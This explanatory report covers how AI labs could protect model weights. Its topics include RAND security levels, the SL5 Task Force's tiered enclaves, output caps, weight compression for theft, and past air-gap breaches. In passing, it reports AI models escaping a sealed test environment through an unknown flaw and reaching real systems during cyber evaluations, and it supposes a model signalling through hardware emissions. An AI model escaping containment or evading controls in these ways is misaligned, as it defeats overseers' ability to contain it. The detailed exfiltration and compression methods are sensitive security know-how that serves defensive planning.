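RAND wrote that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. A company can often contain the first attacker with monitoring software and a few layers of defence, but the second may also have a zero-day in the monitoring software. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so even an everyday state operation with a $10 million budget can buy several. States also find zero-days themselves and get them from others. Chinese law requires people who discover flaws to report them to the government, and RAND expects the government to know about most of those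 flaws before anyone fixes them.

Suppose a lab has four independent layers of defence, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of holding a working flaw for any given layer. The chance of getting through all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. For a state with a 90 percent chance at each layer, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and even eight layers only reduce that to 43 percent. The percentages are invented, and real layers are never fully independent, but adding layers helps much less against an attacker with a large stockpile of flaws.

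AI is also making attacks easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individual attackers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment.

Supporters of connected labs reply that defenders can use the same AI. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave early access to companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other vetted organisations. *The Hidden Implications of Claude Mythos* says the aim was to give them time to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Each fix might also remove a flaw that a state was saving for later, even if the defender never learns that the state knew about it.

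This could shrink the stockpiles considerably, but only if defenders find the flaws first and every organisation that uses the software installs the fix. Defenders' head start may already be short, since the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates some freely available models as highly as Mythos. According to the same post, Anthropic expected its own weights to become harder to protect, because it is adding computers at several providers, some with less mature security, and attackers' capabilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes the other ways of copying a model's abilities.

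The other reply is that an attacker who breaks in still has to get terabytes of data out. This is the stronger argument, provided that the limit on outgoing data does not depend on software the same attacker can break. At SL4, RAND calls for enforcing the limit in hardware, on machines physically separate from the rest of the lab. So the best defence of a connected lab against a state with a large stockpile of software flaws already requires partly isolating the weights.

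## The case for isolating only the most sensitive weights and research

If even a connected lab has to put its weights on separate machines, it then has to decide how much else to isolate with them. Supporters of tiered isolation would sort a lab's models and research by how much harm their theft would do, and apply the strictest rules only to the top group. The rest of the company could stay connected to the internet and keep most of its working practices.

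A rule that slows people down does less damage if it covers only a small share of the work. A small protected area is also easier to defend. Lisa Thiergart argued in *Security* that complexity gives attackers more to target, so a lab that wants to reach SL5 has to make its systems radically simpler. A company can't do that to everything its employees use, but it might be able to strip one group of machines down to the few programs needed to train and run a model.

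*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos incident, proposes a modest version of this approach. It would start with models that a company uses only internally, because some of them are more dangerous than any model on sale. Labs keep copies without safety training for use in evaluations. They also deliberately train some models, called "model organisms", to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. Anyone who stole one of these models would have no safeguards to remove. The essay recommends protecting them against at least an OC4 attacker, and presents this as a way for a company to learn before it tightens security elsewhere.

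The SL5 Task Force has worked out a much stricter version in its draft standard, which isolates the research as well as the weights.

### The draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as version 0.1 after an update on June 4. The Task Force's technical group has about 100 members from AI labs, government security and data centre companies. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but note that they do not necessarily endorse everything in the standard.

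The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Many high-security organisations already use that catalogue, so they can quickly see what SL5 would add. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended the same approach for AI data centres until a dedicated standard exists.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised chips and a staff vetting programme. A lab that met every requirement in it would still fall short of SL5, because the Task Force has not yet added most of the ordinary controls.

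Government bodies are working on the same problem. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop on AI data centres includes a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 overlay, followed by one from RAND on a standard for SL3. A few days later, NIST released its draft analysis of threats and security gaps for comment in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

### Three layers

The design has an ordinary company network on the outside, an isolated research network within the company, and one or more weight enclaves inside the research network.

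| Layer | What it holds | Connections | Code that may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems | Office software, public services | The internet | Whatever the company allows |
| SL5 network | Sensitive research, experiments, lower-risk models | None to outside networks; encrypted links between the company's own secure sites | Untested code in confinement; other software by approval |
| Weight enclave | The most capable models and every system with direct access to their weights | A controlled link to the SL5 network, with a hardware cap on output | Only tested and signed code |

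Training a model, running it, fine-tuning it and examining its inner workings all require direct access to the weights, so all four happen inside an enclave. Each enclave has to fit in one building. A company may have several enclaves in different places, but it may not connect them directly by network. To move more data between them than the output cap allows, staff have to carry encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

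RAND's SL5 requires several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues let an enclave send out results automatically, up to the cap, but only to another isolated network. Someone who got the weights through the capped link would still have to get them out of the SL5 network.

### One experiment, from idea to result

A lab's best model, running in an enclave, could write a short plan for a better way to train models to write software. The plan would cross the capped link into the SL5 network, where a human researcher or a less capable AI model would turn it into code. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this division of labour because a plan takes up very little of the link's capacity.

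Nobody has fully reviewed the new code yet, so it runs on a confined machine, physical or virtual, with few privileges. It can train a small model there to see whether the idea works at all. If it needs a public dataset, the data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software checks the data for material designed to corrupt a model or trick it into misbehaving, and people review some or all of what the software flags.

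Many ideas will fail at this stage, and the lab can discard them without touching the valuable weights. If one works, the lab may want to try it on its best model, which requires sending the code into the enclave. Staff first test the code to a standard meant for defending against attacks by a state, then sign it cryptographically. The chips in the enclave run only code with a valid signature. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights.

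The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave. At an ordinary lab, a researcher types a command, looks at the result, changes a line and tries again, perhaps dozens of times an hour. In the enclave, each change has to go back through testing and signing. This stops a dishonest researcher, or an intruder with a researcher's login, from improvising commands next to the weights. The ban probably hinders people who study what happens inside models the most, because they usually explore the weights without knowing in advance what they are looking for.

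When the run finishes, the scores and a summary go back over the capped link. Hardware enforces the cap, as at RAND's SL4. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap, but would have each company set it low enough that copying the weights would take impractically long. This works only if the weights are much larger than the results the lab needs. To keep the results small, they suggest summarising them inside the enclave and deleting the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

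Members of the Task Force have considered even narrower links. On the forum Hacker News, the user luiscosio, who described working on SL5, mentioned prototypes that would pass a model's answers over a serial cable, a light signal or sound. He said they weren't practical for today's models and were meant for thinking about far more capable ones.

### Which models go into the enclave

Thiergart and colleagues call the models that belong in an enclave "covered models". The company sets the capability thresholds above which a model is covered and needs SL5 protection. Their draft doesn't include a specific test or score. Their main example is a model that can automate AI research, which they expect to be worth more for the company's own research than for serving customers.

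AI companies already tie security to capability thresholds, as in the if-then commitments of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

A company that sets its own SL5 threshold has a conflict of interest. The public can't reach any part of the SL5 network, so the company can't sell direct access to a covered model. This gives it a strong commercial reason to set the threshold just above its best-selling product. Outside testing could help show whether the threshold is too high. According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order directs federal officials to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. That process could provide such a test, at least for hacking.

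Some research also needs protection even though it contains no weights. Thiergart and colleagues would protect research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. They would also protect the data that goes into covered models, since an attacker could use it to plant a hidden flaw, and the models' answers, since an attacker could train an imitation on them. Most of this material would be in the SL5 network, outside the enclaves.

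### Cables between sites

The SL5 network can join several data centres and offices, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, so researchers would not have to move to a remote site. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". If an attacker knows of a flaw in one manufacturer's device, the other should still keep the data secret.

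The second device, like any added layer of defence, helps less against a state with a large stockpile of unreported flaws. Thiergart and colleagues would accept devices certified to a US standard for commercial encryption, but say that government-grade devices might be preferable if the government cooperates. Using two devices also creates a reliability problem, because the link goes down if either one fails safely by blocking traffic.

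The draft uses "air-gapped" loosely for both inner layers. Cables run between sites, and each enclave has managed interfaces for bringing code in and sending results out. A remote attacker would have some ways in, though far fewer than at an ordinary lab.

### How much of a SCIF to build

Every room connected to the SL5 network has to meet a subset of the ICD 705 rules for SCIFs. A company that worries only about the theft of weights and encryption keys has to meet fewer of these rules than one that also worries about sabotage, the theft of research ideas, or an AI model acting against its developer.

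Soundproofing can keep an eavesdropper from overhearing a research idea, but it does little to protect two terabytes of weights, which are too large to read aloud. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet sorted the rules by threat, and their summary of the construction requirements includes soundproofing for every secure area. They think SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705. According to NIST, Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, presented an overlay called AI705 for work areas and protection against emissions at the July workshop.

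Thiergart and colleagues want the racks inside an enclave to have their own radio shielding, in addition to any in the walls. It would have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, over most of the radio spectrum. They want it partly because an advanced AI model might be able to send messages by varying the emissions of its own hardware. They have not settled whether companies need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave should be a separate rack, room or building.

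As written, the draft saves less on buildings and staff than its tiers suggest. A researcher who writes untested code in the SL5 network and never touches the weights still works in a SCIF-like room. Anyone without the company's highest vetting level, which the draft describes as the level for custodians of the weights, must be escorted the whole time they are in such a room. RAND's Sella Nevo expected only small groups to work under the strictest rules, but the draft would apply many of those rules to the whole research staff.

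The Task Force could allow less secure rooms and less strict vetting in the outer part of the SL5 network. That would make the network cheaper to build and more pleasant to work in, but it would also make the research kept there easier for a foreign intelligence service to reach.

### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants frontier labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology puts this at three to six months. Until a lab makes that decision, it could keep working much as it does now.

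Six months isn't enough time to put up a shielded building or design a chip, so a lab has to do that work before it knows whether it will need the result. It may pay for secure rooms that it never uses at full strictness. Some of the preparation is cheap, and *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends starting with steps that don't slow anyone down, such as laying extra network cables without connecting them, or recording (with consent) which websites employees use, to find out what an isolated network would break.

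By October 2026, Anthropic had started preparing for air-gapped work. It had examined the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need, and begun adding them to its real systems.

The enclaves may be built too late for the models they are meant to protect. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be one to two years from building its successor without human help. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, now weeks or months away. If that happens, the first models that need an enclave could exist a year or more before the enclaves do. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks such a gap is likely unless the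 industry changes course.

Because the top tier would take time to build, a lab may need a cruder version in the meantime, such as a single isolated room for its best model, without custom chips or links to other sites. Full isolation would take at least as long to build, so the delay isn't a reason to prefer it.

### What the Task Force doesn't know

Several of the open questions that Thiergart and colleagues list are central to the design, including their doubts about company vetting and long cables. If nobody can protect the cables from a state, the company would have to train each model at a single site or find a way to train it across sites by carrying drives between them.

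They also say that the best available methods for detecting malicious training data aren't good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and that reliable detection needs a research breakthrough. Screening matters because an isolated lab still needs a constant supply of new data and software from outside.

Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether a company can provide any meaningful assurance by certifying its own secure rooms. The person who signs the certificate works for the company's executives, who will want it signed when they are behind schedule.

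### When a model moves up too late

Tiers work only if the lab knows early enough which models belong at the top. Suppose it trains a model on ordinary systems, releases it, and discovers three months later that better tools have pushed it over the SL5 threshold. By then there are copies on the servers that handle customers' requests, as well as backups, snapshots from earlier in training and versions that other teams have fine-tuned. RAND warned about this problem of less secure copies. Moving the main copy into an enclave doesn't protect the others, and a state may already have stolen one.

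*Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that a lab may never evaluate a model that it fine-tuned for a small internal project, even if the fine-tuning made the model more dangerous. The essay recommends that labs keep an inventory of all internal models and automatically check what each one can do, which internal systems it can reach and how it differs from the original. A simpler rule would be to give every copy and derivative the same protection as the original until someone shows that it needs less.

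To avoid the problem, a lab has to predict a model's abilities and put the model in the enclave before training starts. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI already accepts part of this principle. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach, the framework's highest capability threshold.

The forecast must also cover the six months it takes to activate SL5. The same essay cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold in six months (2^1.5). A lab that waits until its current model reaches the threshold would probably have a much more capable one before the enclave was ready. It should therefore set the threshold well below the level it fears, and accept that it will isolate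 some models that don't need it.

### When the lower tier is the way in

A lab has to keep sending code into the enclave, so an attacker can try to hide something harmful in that code. The SL5 network is the obvious place to do this because it runs unreviewed programs, many written by AI, and takes in data from outside. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design data to mislead the AI systems that review code. An attacker who corrupted the tests or stole the signing keys could get a malicious program into the enclave with a valid signature. Even programs without malicious code are a risk, because an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

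The layers still help a great deal against weight theft. A malicious program in the enclave would have to send the weights through the capped link, store them unnoticed somewhere in the SL5 network, and then find a way out of a network with no outside connection. Confinement also fails more safely here than at an ordinary lab, because a program that escaped its confined machine would still be cut off from the internet. Anthropic made isolation from the internet the default for cyber evaluations after the incidents in which its models reached real systems.

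The enclave protects research ideas much less than it protects weights. The code for a valuable training method might fill only a few megabytes, and it is kept in the SL5 network because researchers need it for their experiments. An attacker who only wants that code doesn't have to enter the enclave and isn't slowed by the cap on its output. A company that considers its ideas as valuable as its weights therefore has to defend the SL5 network almost as strictly as the enclave, which brings it close to full isolation.

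The company's ordinary systems can help an attacker too. A foreign intelligence service could use calendars, personnel files and purchase orders to learn who works in the secure rooms, who is unhappy there and which supplier delivers the equipment. If the lower tier is much less secure than the top one, a state may start there and spend a year or two collecting this information.

### When everything valuable is at the top

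Tiered security saves money only if the top tier stays small. That will be difficult at the labs the draft is mainly for, where the most capable model does most of the research. Every chip that runs the model has to be in an enclave, so a lab that uses most of its computers to train and run covered models would need to put most of them in enclaves.

The results leaving the enclave may also become large. Suppose 100,000 copies of a model work inside it, each producing 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes per token. Together they would produce 20 megabytes a second. A link fast enough to carry all that text could also leak a model with a trillion weights, about two terabytes, in less than 28 hours. If the lab lets out only 5 percent of the text, the link can be 20 times slower, and copying the weights would take about 23 days. These numbers are only illustrative, but they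 show why Thiergart and colleagues want models to do their thinking inside the enclave and send out short plans. Human supervisors outside would then see much less of what the models were doing, unless they could inspect the full record in the enclave.

Even when tiers no longer save much on buildings, they can keep the number of people with direct access to the weights low. Most researchers would send requests and signed code to the enclave and never log in to the machines that hold the weights. A big enclave that runs few programs and has a few dozen custodians is much easier to watch than a lab where thousands of employees and their laptops can reach the same servers.

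The top tier will also keep growing if labs add models and never remove them. A model that is years ahead of its rivals today may be no better in 18 months than one anyone can download. The draft has no procedure for moving a model down a tier, and security staff have little reason to suggest it, since they would be blamed for a theft but get no credit for faster research. A lab could give each model's covered status an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping the model in the enclave.

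## What isolation adds once outgoing data is capped

RAND's SL4 and the draft SL5 standard both limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This limit still works after other defences have failed. Even an attacker who controls every computer in the building would need years to send a terabyte through a cable that carries a couple of kilobytes a second. This raises the question of what a developer would gain by removing the cable altogether.

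### How long a theft takes

RAND suggests that at SL4, total output in a year should stay below about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB a second, so copying the whole file would take 20 years.

A thief doesn't need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a copy rounded to 4 bits still works fairly well and takes up only 250 GB, which would take five years to steal at the capped rate. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each word, so a quarter of the file might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one, and preferably less. Stealing a tenth, or 100 GB, would take two years, and by then newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one.

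RAND's example for SL3 is much looser. It would let researchers run any code next to the weights, with at most 50 accounts and a quota of 1 GB of output a month for each. An attacker who controlled all the accounts could take 50 GB a month and would have the whole 250 GB copy in five months. That rate is 600 GB a year, but RAND's rule of thumb for this option, 1 percent of the weights a year, would allow only 10 GB. RAND also seems to confuse bits with bytes when it describes a limit of 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second. The limit is about 110 bytes per second, or nearly 900 bits. A developer that copies these figures should first work out how much all the accounts could take together.

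RAND's SL5 allows up to 50 GB a month to leave the completely isolated network, which for a 1 TB model is 12 times as much as SL4 allows. Even with this higher limit, the isolated network protects the weights because several people review whatever leaves, someone carries it out by hand, and nobody outside has a live connection to the machines.

### Better compression shortens the times

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that a thief may be able to shrink the file much further than RAND's 2024 discounts assume. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it after stealing it. The researchers split each layer's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, and repeated the process on the remaining errors.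 They then repaired the model with a little extra training.

The most thorough test compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. This was reported as 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold. After the repair, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The repair used one billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 percent of the amount used to train the original model.

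The results for a larger model were worse. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so a thief who trained it longer might do better. Their figures of 100-fold compression and more come from Llama-3-70B, for which they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked.

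The table applies these figures to a 1 TB model, assuming that the attacker uses the entire link.

| What the thief copies | Size | At SL4 (50 GB a year) | Through 50 SL3 accounts (50 GB a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full 16-bit file | 1,000 GB | 20 years | 20 months |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 5 years | 5 months |
| RAND's effective size, one tenth | 100 GB | 2 years | 2 months |
| A 16-fold compressed copy | 62.5 GB | 15 months | 5 weeks |
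| A 100-fold compressed copy | 10 GB | 10 weeks | 6 days |

The SL4 times don't depend on the size of the model, because the cap is a share of the weights. At a cap of 5 percent a year, stealing the weights would take 20 years divided by the compression ratio. To make theft take two years at 100-fold compression, a developer would need a cap of 0.5 percent a year, or 5 GB a year for a 1 TB model.

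Compression weakens the isolated network's rules too. RAND says a disc or drive leaving an SL5 network should hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. A model compressed 100-fold would fit on one, so the developer would depend on the reviewers to notice that the file was mislabeled.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways of making weights harder to steal. Extra training made a model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They also tried regularly scrambling the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, but this looked weak because an attacker can largely reverse the scrambling mathematically. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. The watermark survived light retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It also helps only after the theft.

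### Research fits under the cap, but a public service doesn't

At about 4 bytes a token, 50 GB a year is about 34 million tokens, or 25 million words, a day. That is plenty for a research team, since reading it all in a working day would take more than 200 people, and most experiments produce scores and charts that take up far less space.

SL4's cap on outgoing data is far too low for a popular product. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. At that rate, a 1 TB model could serve about 4,600 users under the cap, or about 90 if each also wanted one picture a day. A company could spread its customers over ten sites, each with its own cap, but an attacker who broke into all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each.

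Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful about public use in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which he wrote for the AI safety research group Redwood Research in February 2024. He expected a company's best model to generate, over its lifetime, not many more tokens than it has weights. If it generated far more, the company should have spent more on training a better model. He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for every person on earth. If the company compressed the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. His colleague's small experiment got just below 1 bit per token, and at that rate the books would be about as large as the model. Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful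 layer of defence.

Since then, traffic seems to have grown much faster than models have. *text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap that let all this text through would delay a thief by only about a day. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB of text a day for each data centre and 1 to 10 TB for a model, which also implies a delay of about a day. These are outsiders' guesses, but even if they are ten times too high, a cap that customers would accept is hundreds of times looser than RAND's.

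The post accompanies *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing the text so that the cap can be lower. A small language model predicts what a larger one would write, so the system only has to send the parts the small model gets wrong. With versions of the small model tuned to different topics, the method reduced chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. A company could put a copy of the small model on each side of the capped link if it didn't mind that model being stolen.

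Compressing the text tenfold would extend the one day to ten. If the attacker also compresses the weights 16-fold, the ten days shrink to about 15 hours. The recent advances in compression have roughly cancelled out, and may have slightly favoured the attacker.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much narrower link, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Claude Opus, a stronger model, answered them, so only ten bits had to cross the link. Haiku then revised its work. On harder tests, Haiku's revisions solved 7 to 38 percent of the problems that it had first got wrong and a stronger model had got right.

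Most of this improvement did not depend on Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did almost as well on programming problems (36 percent, compared with 38 percent with Opus's help) and better on competition mathematics (11 percent, compared with 7 percent). Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered, which would not be available in real use. According to the post, the method is not ready for production. The idea may still be useful for a few extremely dangerous models, which could advise a weaker model over a very slow link without serving customers directly.

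These calculations may explain the "heated debate" among RAND's experts over whether output limits are worth having. RAND doesn't give their reasoning, but each side is right about a different use. A strict cap barely hinders a research system and makes theft very slow. A public service can't work under a strict cap, and with a loose one the weights could be stolen in about a day.

### A loose cap buys time to notice

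Even a cap that would let an attacker steal the weights in a day can be useful, because the attacker would have to use the link's whole capacity and every customer's request would fail in the meantime. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to mix the stolen data into normal traffic, which would take much longer. Anthropic uses its own limits to gain time in this way.

Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who tries to stay hidden. The attacker has broken into a server that runs a model with 1.8 trillion weights, controls 200,000 fake customer accounts, and hides stolen data in a tenth of the text those accounts receive. Stealing the uncompressed weights this way would take 6,000 days. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing on any given day, the attacker has about a 0.25 percent chance of finishing undetected. With 32-fold compression, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds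 83 percent of the time. Their calculation assumes that the chance of detection stays the same however much the attacker takes. Also, 32-fold is slightly beyond the strongest compression they tested fully, which had already lowered the small test model's MMLU score by 8 points.

Defenders can also check whether the text contains hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a server's answers against what the model should have written, given the same prompt and random seed. To avoid being caught, an attacker would have to hide data in the choice of words at a low rate, and the paper proves an upper limit on that rate under mild assumptions. This would work well with a cap, since the attacker could use only a small part of an already slow link.

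### What an attacker can do over a slow link

A cap makes only large files harder to steal. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long and would cross RAND's SL4 link in a fiftieth of a second. If the attacker already had an encrypted backup of the weights, the key would be all they needed to read it. A 10,000-word research report would take about 40 seconds, or less if the attacker compressed it with Rinberg and colleagues' method. A few megabytes of training code would take an hour or so. Companies also adapt models with small add-on files called LoRAs, which are typically 10 to 200 MB and would take two to 35 hours.

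The attacker could also leave the weights where they are and use the model there. Greenblatt thought this was considerably less bad than theft but would still cause huge problems. An attacker who used 1 percent of the SL4 link's capacity could receive about 250,000 words a day from a model with its safeguards turned off. The company can, however, end this by shutting the attacker out.

A state might also want to damage the model. It could delete the weights, spoil a training run, or change the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. An output cap wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to get something in. A cap on incoming data wouldn't help much either, because labs have to bring in large amounts of text and software, and a malicious program can be a few kilobytes long.

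RAND's report covers only theft, so a developer can't assume that an SL4 system would resist sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to keep models secret, available and safe from tampering. They point out that a state that can't get such a model has a strong reason to stop its rivals from having one.

Cutting the link makes all these attacks harder. Over a live connection, an attacker can explore the network and try again when something fails. To attack an isolated network, they have to write a program in advance for machines they may never have seen, get it inside with a delivery or an employee, and rely on it to work without further instructions. They then need another way to get the results out. States have managed this, and researchers have found ways to send small amounts of data out of disconnected machines by sound or radio, but attacking an isolated network is much slower and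 riskier than logging in over a live connection.

Isolation adds less if the link is already narrow. An attacker on RAND's SL4 link has to find a flaw in the simple chips that guard it or abuse a permitted request. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks developers to compare their security software frequently with a protected reference copy, which should reveal many kinds of tampering. Cables that carry data in only one direction would help further. Greenblatt suggested using them for incoming data, and RAND includes them at SL4 to send security logs to a separate network where nobody can edit them. An inbound-only cable can still carry in a malicious program, and an outbound-only cable can still leak data.

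For a developer worried only about a network thief taking the weights of a research model, a strict hardware cap provides most of the protection, and full disconnection adds fairly little. Disconnection adds much more if the developer also fears sabotage or the theft of keys and code. Thiergart and colleagues use both the cap and disconnection. If someone finds a way into the isolated network, the cap still limits the damage, even if nobody notices the intrusion.

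### Copying a model through its answers

Neither a cap nor an isolated building stops someone from learning from a model's answers. *Model extraction* means working out the weights from the answers to many carefully chosen questions. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a commercial language model, only a small part of it, through its ordinary public interface. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that an attacker could gradually obtain approximate weights or details of the architecture this way.

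The US agencies' September 2026 warning about Chinese firms suggests that distillation is the more practical threat. Brown and colleagues note that distilled copies typically perform significantly worse than the original. According to the Google DeepMind paper, a model's refusals might also keep its most dangerous abilities out of the copy, since the copier can't train on answers the model won't give. Someone who wants those abilities in full still has good reason to steal the weights.

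A cap strict enough to stop weight theft may not stop distillation. SL4's cap of 50 GB a year is about 12.5 billion tokens of text, so a customer who bought a tenth of that would have more than a billion tokens to train on. Under RAND's countermeasures for distillation, a developer can limit how much each account may ask, look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and add a little noise to the token probabilities returned with each answer. Copiers can respond by opening more accounts and asking questions that look more ordinary.

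The surest way to prevent distillation by outsiders is to keep them from using the model at all, as Thiergart and colleagues would do for covered models. But a company can restrict a model to internal use without building a SCIF-like facility.

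## How isolated networks have been breached

Spies have been getting malware onto isolated networks for about two decades, nearly always on a USB drive or another object that someone carried in. These cases are a reasonable guide to what a state could do to an isolated AI lab, but an imperfect one, because the attackers wanted to steal documents or break machinery, and no public case involves a file of several hundred gigabytes.

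### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it.

RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that a mechanic carried the Stuxnet worm into Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on a USB device, which he plugged into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. The planners reportedly set up several front companies to get him into the plant, and they attacked five vendors first. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* recounts that the worm then exploited a Windows flaw and set off a chain of events that destroyed numerous centrifuges. It changed their speed while the operators'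 screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

An antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far outside Iran. The security company Symantec later found a version that was in circulation by November 2007, so the operation went unnoticed for at least two and a half years.

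The attackers wrote the Stuxnet worm to recognise its target and act without instructions, and they didn't need it to send anything back out. The missing internet connection therefore did little to protect the centrifuges once the worm was inside. The attackers did need to know the plant's equipment in great detail. A state that wanted to spoil a training run might find this easier, because it could buy similar servers and practise on much of the same software.

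### Agent.BTZ

In 2008 a worm called Agent.BTZ got onto the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, gave the official account in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). A foreign intelligence agency had put the malware on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. RAND adds that the drive came from a car park on the base. The worm reached a network run by US Central Command from the laptop and spread unnoticed on both classified and unclassified systems.

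The worm could cross between the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks because staff were already carrying data across by hand. *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Pentagon news story, describes someone using a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Lynn said that until then the Pentagon had not believed anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

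The Washington Post later reported that NSA analysts noticed the worm in October 2008, when it tried to contact its controllers from inside a classified network. The antivirus company F-Secure had described the same worm in June, so it may have been on military machines for months. The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly a year, according to slides by the security researcher Mordechai Guri (2018).

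It is less clear what the worm achieved. *Defense Department Confirms Critical Cyber-attack* (Prince, 2010) reported that Lynn called the episode the most significant breach of US military computers ever. But Lynn wrote only that data could be transferred from the infected networks to outside servers, not that any had been. Some of the troops who worked to contain the worm doubted that foreign spies had aimed it at the Pentagon, according to Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*. If they were right, the case is in one way more worrying, because the worm would have reached classified networks without anyone trying to put it there.

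### Seventeen tools for crossing the gap

The broadest public evidence comes from the Slovak security company ESET (2021), which compared every known set of malware, or "framework", built to attack air-gapped networks. It found 17, produced over about 15 years, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. RAND describes all 17 as suspected work by states. Urgent Communications lists tools linked to Chinese and South Korean groups and one from a group probably affiliated with the NSA. ESET knew three others only from leaked documents that describe their use between 2013 and 2016.

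Every framework used USB drives to move data across the air gap. In the more common kind of attack, the attacker first infects an office computer, usually with a malicious email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. When that person later uses the drive on the isolated network, the malware runs, collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is plugged back into the office computer, the malware sends the files to the attacker. The rarer kind involves no internet-connected computer, and all the evidence suggests that someone on site handles the drives.

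About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance which files to look for and could not correct a mistake or send an update. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. These limits are a real handicap compared with an attack over a live connection.

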